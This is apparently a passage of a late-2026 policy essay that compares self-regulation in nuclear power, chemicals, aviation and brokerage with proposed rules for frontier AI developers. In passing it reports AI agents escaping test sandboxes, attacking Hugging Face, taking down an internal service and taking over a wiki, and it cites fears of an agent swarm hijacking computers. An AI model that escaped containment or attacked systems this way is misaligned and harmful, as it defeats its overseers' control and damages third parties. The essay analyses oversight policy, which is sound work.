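The most likely reason is that the auditors were checking paperwork. To be certified, a company had to show that it had a system for setting and reviewing safety goals, but it didn't have to reach a particular level of emissions. The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now advertises more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 per cent fall in the most serious process accidents since 2017 (*Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers*, 2026). But these are members' own figures, and without a comparison with other companies they can't show that the audits caused the fall.

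This should concern AI policymakers because most of the audits now planned for frontier developers resemble the chemical industry's. If Illinois's auditors check only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass. Auditors would learn much more by trying to break out of the developer's sandbox.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no other airline knew about the incident.

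The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports. NASA can't punish anyone in aviation. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards, and put the reports in a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now file around 100,000 reports a year.

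Someone who reports to NASA gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report as evidence against them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

- they sent the report within ten days;
- the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime or an accident;
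- it did not raise doubts about their competence;
- the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A pilot gains nothing by reporting that they flew drunk, but one who strays from an assigned altitude has a good reason to report it that evening, because a controller may already have noticed.

Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports and agrees on a remedy, such as retraining. These programmes exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety. Under a third scheme, an airline normally avoids a fine if it finds that it has accidentally broken a rule, tells the FAA before the FAA finds out, and fixes the problem. Airlines take part because they avoid penalties and can learn from other airlines' near misses, and because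 a crash at one airline may make passengers afraid to fly with any of them.

All of this is voluntary, but strict law backs it. Airlines must report accidents to the government immediately, and the FAA can ground an aircraft or an entire airline. The FAA's promise of leniency gives people a reason to take part only because it punishes violations in other cases.

The number of crashes the reports have prevented is hard to measure. The reports can't show how common a mistake is either, since people choose what to report. Regulators can also be too lenient with those who report. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselage. The FAA's local office accepted the disclosure but let the aircraft keep flying for days. The public heard about it only after two FAA inspectors went to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid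 $7.5 million.

AI developers have no equivalent of NASA to report to. The incident reports that SB 53 requires rarely cover near misses, and plaintiffs can use anything else a developer admits against it. An engineer who notices odd traffic from a sandbox may report it inside the company, but engineers at rival companies won't learn from it unless the company's managers choose to publish it.

### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

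The EPA has made a similar offer to factories since the 1990s. If a company looks for its own violations, discloses them and corrects them, the agency reduces or waives the penalty. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which companies behaved better after making this kind of commitment.

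Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to behave well but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

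Inspection may help while threats hurt because inspectors keep coming back, whereas a company that commits to regulating itself only to escape a particular penalty has got what it wanted as soon as the regulator backs off. The companies weren't randomly assigned to inspections or threats, so some of the difference may reflect what kind of company volunteers without a threat.

Both findings give reason to doubt that AI developers will keep the commitments they made in 2026, mostly under heavy public pressure. No government inspector regularly visits their test environments to check compliance. The threat of a law may lead companies to make promises, as the models of pre-emptive self-regulation predict, but Short and Toffel's results suggest that it does much less to make companies keep them.

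### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. Aviation programmes also protect people who admit mistakes.

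| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation reporting | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Expert outsiders inspect every company | Every two years | Only since 2005, and mainly the paperwork | Yes, the FAA does | At two developers, by invitation |
| Poor performance has a definite cost | Higher premiums and pressure from other executives | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | Normal penalties for those who don't report | None in the voluntary rules |
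| A regulator can stop dangerous work | Yes | Under separate laws | Yes | Not clearly, for experiments |
| Companies can admit mistakes safely | Yes, the grades stay private | Yes, but they grade themselves | Yes, by law | No |

A shared reputation was not enough to make Responsible Care work. Chemical companies knew that the public blamed all of them for Bhopal, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem. AI developers share a reputation among legislators, who write laws for all of them at once, but less so among customers, who can move to a rival after a scandal.

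AI developers have made the most progress on inspection, but they would find INPO's method hard to copy. Utilities could lend each other inspectors because they had few valuable secrets. The official in charge of offshore drilling told the National Commission's investigators that oil companies might resist a similar body because inspections could reveal confidential technology to competitors. That worry is much stronger in AI, where Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence in case it helped rivals. AI inspectors would therefore have to come from independent organisations, which would need a lot of money to match industry salaries. For comparison, INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010.

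AI developers face almost no sanctions. No insurer covers all the frontier developers and requires them to accept inspections, and a developer that ended its arrangement with METR would lose some goodwill but could keep training models. Developers could easily imitate INPO's private meeting by letting evaluators grade their containment and show the results to all the chief executives. The executives are competitive and would hate to come last, but embarrassment alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

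A credible regulator is arguably the most important condition for self-regulation to work, because INPO's warnings and the FAA's leniency both depended on one. Developers have some reason to fear the Trump administration, which has reportedly held up releases, but it hasn't published criteria they could meet to earn leniency. If the legislature approves it, California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models would be closer to the NRC's.

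### Is competition the real difference?

The most serious objection to using INPO as a model is that its members barely competed, a point King and Lenox take from Rees. In the 1980s, most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, and state officials set prices that let them recover reasonable costs. A utility that spent more on safety could usually charge its customers for it without losing them to a less careful utility. An AI developer that spends an extra month on containment may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

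Later events weaken this objection, though they don't remove it. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete to sell their electricity. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared reactors before and after the sales and found that safety did not get worse and by some measures improved. Airlines also compete fiercely on price and still share reports of their near misses, so competition by itself evidently doesn't destroy a safety programme.

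However, the NRC and the FAA require the most expensive safety measures of every reactor owner and airline, so none can undercut the others by skipping them. Competing reactor owners also lose money whenever a plant is offline, including when the NRC shuts it down as unsafe, so safety is often profitable. By contrast, a frontier developer can have a serious containment failure and resume testing within days, as OpenAI did after its agents took down one of the company's own services in July.

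Reactors also change slowly. The National Commission said that INPO inspects a limited number of fixed sites with a few familiar designs, and doubted that its methods would transfer unchanged to an oil industry that keeps moving to new places and adopting new technology. AI developers change their models and test environments much faster than that. An inspection every two years would miss most of a developer's experiments, and inspectors would agree less about what makes a good sandbox than INPO did about what makes a good control room.

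A developer would have much more reason to invest in containment if an escape automatically stopped that type of test until an outsider had approved the repairs. It would then be in roughly the same position as a utility whose reactor the NRC has closed. The attorneys general of fifteen states have asked OpenAI for something similar but have not required it.

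## Why do some developers ask for binding rules, and which forms are proposed?

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each asked the US government for binding rules on frontier AI, while Meta opposed outside review of models before release. The three companies' June proposals mostly covered releases. After the summer's breaches, Anthropic and OpenAI extended their requests to experiments, and Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block a training run. Congress hasn't enacted any of these proposals.

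### Why a company might want to be bound

In the two-company game, each developer earns 20 if both skip containment and 40 if both contain their tests. Each would therefore earn 20 more under a law that reliably made both contain their tests, so both have a reason to lobby for one. Each would earn even more, 55, under a law that bound only its rival. Developers in this position should agree that they need common rules but disagree about their content.

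Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an early outline of a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because a single company could endanger the public however careful the others were. Dawn reports that Anthropic had already said in June that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

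Amodei also says he has become more worried, and his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons. AI has sped up AI research since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

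A law can also protect developers from the government. On 12 June, federal officials used export-control powers to suspend all foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models, according to Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* The newsletter opposes licensing AI models but said the suspension might lead to something far worse than licensing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that officials can already block without warning loses less by accepting a regulator, and may gain if the regulator has to follow a procedure. Amodei asks for a procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

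OpenAI also asks for binding rules because it wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which would give it one set of rules to follow. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures it has proposed.

### What the companies asked for in June

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei called for compulsory testing like that for cars, aircraft and drugs, and for the power to block or reverse unsafe releases. The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published that month is more tentative. It offers legislators several ways to block dangerous models and suggests that they might start with a lighter one. In the main option, a federal agency could fine a developer or stop it from deploying more models, but only after certain failures, such as a missing report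 or an independent evaluator's finding that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's framework would affect experiments mainly by requiring a risk report every six months, covering any internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. It would also require outsiders who receive models with reduced safeguards to maintain suitable security. That duty would apply to a testing firm like Irregular, but it is aimed at people who might misuse a model and may not cover a model that escapes on its own.

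OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Developers would have to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", so this requirement might not have covered the escape of an unreleased model from a test.

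Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would check the developer's procedures once a year and report confidentially to FARO.

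In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* reports that its tests would later become compulsory. Its role would extend beyond releases, because it could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). Hassabis hoped it would start work by the end of the year, but it appears that no such body has.

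### How the requests changed after the breaches

In September, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, extended the company's requests in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wants developers to be required to warn an organisation promptly in writing if a model gets past its security controls during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Hugging Face had no right to such a warning in July. Lehane also wants governments to set standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say who would give the order.

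Amodei's November outline goes further. As Stanton summarises it, a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, perhaps by making developers wait before they use a much stronger model to research its successors.

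This is the closest any leading developer has come to asking for an ethics board with a veto. But the company might not need separate approval to run a hacking test on a model it has already assessed, since the assessment would be due when training or internal use began. Legislators could close this gap by requiring a new assessment whenever a developer reduces a model's safeguards.

Meta, by contrast, rejects the premise of pre-release review, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, a comparison of five companies' positions. Zuckerberg argues in *The Future is for Everyone* that safety depends on a balance of power, and he distrusts plans that concentrate AI in a few institutions. Instead of pre-release review, Meta suggests that developers give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. Officials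 would see a model earlier than a release test would allow, but this wouldn't entitle them to stop the training. Meta's own independent board would approve the company's safety criteria and check releases against them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

| Proposal | Releases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | An agency could block them, under one of several designs | Reports on the riskiest internal models |
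| Hassabis, July | Access for up to 30 days, voluntary at first | A possible coordinated slowdown |
| Google, June | The developer attests that it followed its framework | Yearly audits, and perhaps standards for testing |
| Meta, August | No outside review | Early government access to models in training |
| OpenAI, June and September | Compulsory evaluation without a veto | Periodic assessments, warnings to victims and standards for stopping |
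| Amodei, November | The government could block them | Risk assessments, and the government could block training and internal use |

None of these proposals includes a registry of planned tests. Microsoft came closest in 2023, when it proposed advance notice of large training runs and licences for the data centres used for them, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

### How American brokers regulate themselves

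Google and Hassabis both cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees about 3,000 American brokerage firms. Google says FINRA and similar private bodies write and enforce binding rules for their members, subject to a government agency's final veto.

A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join FINRA. Its members fund it, and people from the industry hold some of its board seats, but not a majority. FINRA has to submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms, and it can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public, and no AI evaluator can impose such a sanction.

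Suppose a law gave an AI body the same powers, and a developer wanted to run a hacking test with the safeguards off.

1. **Membership:** The developer has to belong to the body. Google would admit companies that have already developed a frontier model, which leaves out a company still training its first. The law would need to make membership compulsory before such a run starts.
2. **Rules:** The body drafts a containment standard, covering network access, monitoring and automatic stops. Developers know which precautions are practical, but they also know which are cheap.
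3. **Government approval:** A federal agency publishes the draft. Companies that agents might attack can object to it, and the agency can send it back.
4. **The plan:** The developer files its test plan, and the body's examiners approve or refuse it. FINRA doesn't approve individual trades, but a broker does need its permission to make a material change to its business, so prior approval has a precedent.
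5. **The test:** Examiners can read the logs while the agents work. If an agent gets out, the test stops and the developer warns the victim.
6. **Penalties:** The body can fine the developer or suspend its right to run such tests. The developer can appeal to the agency.

The last step has a legal weakness. In 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA, a private body, from expelling Alpine Securities under a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision, because FINRA was exercising government power without supervision. A developer could object on similar grounds if a private AI body ordered it to halt a training run immediately. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the federal agency issue the order, or by writing automatic stops into rules the agency had already approved.

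Google's version of the idea would do much less about this test. Nobody outside the company would have to see the plan. The developer would attest to its good conduct only if it later released a materially new model. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, such as published model descriptions, and the company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report. Google wants FARO to maintain standards for building and testing models, so the body could develop into something stronger. But in its first years, its audits would probably resemble the paperwork audits that did little for chemical plants.

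### A government agency or private verifiers?

A government testing agency could halt an experiment without the legal doubts that surround a private body, and it could use classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. But it would struggle to attract enough expert staff to keep up with thousands of tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) points out that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including standards and qualified assessors, doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

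Political interference is another risk, given how officials handled model releases in June. Anthropic suggests several protections, such as making the agency go to court or letting it act only on listed violations, but these would also slow the agency down. An agency that has to sue first is of little use when AI agents are already attacking a server, so Anthropic's framework would allow temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have met that standard.

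Private verifiers could expand faster. California's SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. OpenAI supports it but would prefer a federal scheme in which CAISI certified the verifiers. Developers who can choose their verifier may pick the most lenient, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the verifiers and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that the industry pay the verifiers from a common fund. METR would then have less reason to worry that a harsh report might discourage the next developer from hosting it. But a verifier can stop a dangerous test only if the law requires developers to get its approval first.

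Automated AI research is especially hard for outsiders to monitor because it happens inside the company and may never produce a separate product. OpenAI proposes that developers share measurements of it with CAISI, that certified assessors periodically check the figures using CAISI's methods, and that developers publish only a redacted account. OpenAI argues that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition, but in Armstrong's race model, sharing them among rivals could make the race more dangerous. Filing them confidentially with the government makes sense because it avoids giving them to rivals.

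These filings would be more like a trial's running data than its registration, because CAISI would learn how fast research had been going, not what the company was about to try. CAISI could only pass the information to people with the power to act. Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind developers directly. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving future models.

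### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. An agreement among developers to delay their next models could look like such a restriction, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because competing on price would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that antitrust law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

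Amodei accepts in his September essay that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI asks in its blueprint for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence, test methods and lessons from incidents. Sharing those is much less risky than a joint slowdown. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for neglecting containment, because a developer doesn't need a rival's agreement to seal its own test network or publish its own plans.

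Government supervision can shield agreements from antitrust law even when they restrict competition. In 1975, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. But the exchange had kept those commissions fixed for about four decades under the SEC's supervision, at the expense of investors. An AI body with the same immunity could likewise protect its members from competition while claiming to protect the public.

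### Would the leaders write rules for everyone else?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere feared this when he objected to Amodei's proposals. Karpf (2026) makes a related complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. A slowdown helps the leading company because those behind have less chance to overtake it.

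The proposals partly address this. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so most small companies would be exempt. But a company that grew past those limits would have to follow rules that its largest competitors had helped to write. FINRA has thousands of members, which makes it hard for any one to dominate. An AI body might have half a dozen, so independent directors and a sceptical supervising agency would matter much more.

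Leading companies can also influence which harms the rules cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises Google for proposing a special regulator for frontier dangers while leaving everyday harms mostly to existing law. The takeover of the German wiki did not threaten national security or anyone's life. A regulator with Google's priorities might reasonably have ignored it, although it was an early sign of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach.

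Opponents of regulation worry more about speed than about who writes the rules. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta argues that the US could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres and better protection for model weights, so that American developers can slow down without losing their lead. This depends on the controls working, and Chatham House's experts doubt that restrictions on such valuable technology can fully prevent its spread. Chatham House also observes that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development, which is a good reason to regulate experiments directly if the danger lies in development.

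### Do the companies' actions match their requests?

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and to drop a planned new agency. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic now wants an agency that can act before harm occurs.

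A company may change its mind for good reasons. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks, which would have left developers little to study in the extra time. OpenAI says it now supports some bills it had declined to endorse because capabilities have jumped since then. But the four California bills that Lehane endorsed in September had already passed the legislature, when a company has least to lose by supporting them. He also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although the company opposed it before it passed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

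The White House's 2 June order on model review is harder to interpret. It invited developers of certain advanced models to give the government access before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in name and backed by the threat of export controls. Chatham House says that lobbying reportedly led the administration to weaken a 90-day provision in the order. The reported lobbying casts doubt on the industry's enthusiasm for review, but it isn't clear which companies were involved. Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Meta was the only major American developer that had still not agreed to give access in late June, which is consistent with what Meta later argued.

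The best evidence of sincerity is Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model from November to January, which Stanton reports was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. Two months is a substantial delay in this industry, and no law required it. But outsiders can't tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway, and the company chose both the length of the delay and the conditions for starting again. A company that fears losing its place to less careful rivals could delay training once voluntarily and still need a law to keep doing so.

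### What Congress might do

Federal legislation has largely stalled. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced a bill that would require developers to join a government evaluation programme before deploying an advanced model, but it has not become law. A year later, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he didn't endorse one by name. The administration preferred a voluntary accord. Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

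Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. A spokesperson for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

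A compromise would probably start with the measures OpenAI and Anthropic both support, such as outside assessment and incident reports. A government veto over experiments would be much harder to pass, because OpenAI's blueprint rejects a veto even over releases and Meta doesn't want releases reviewed at all.
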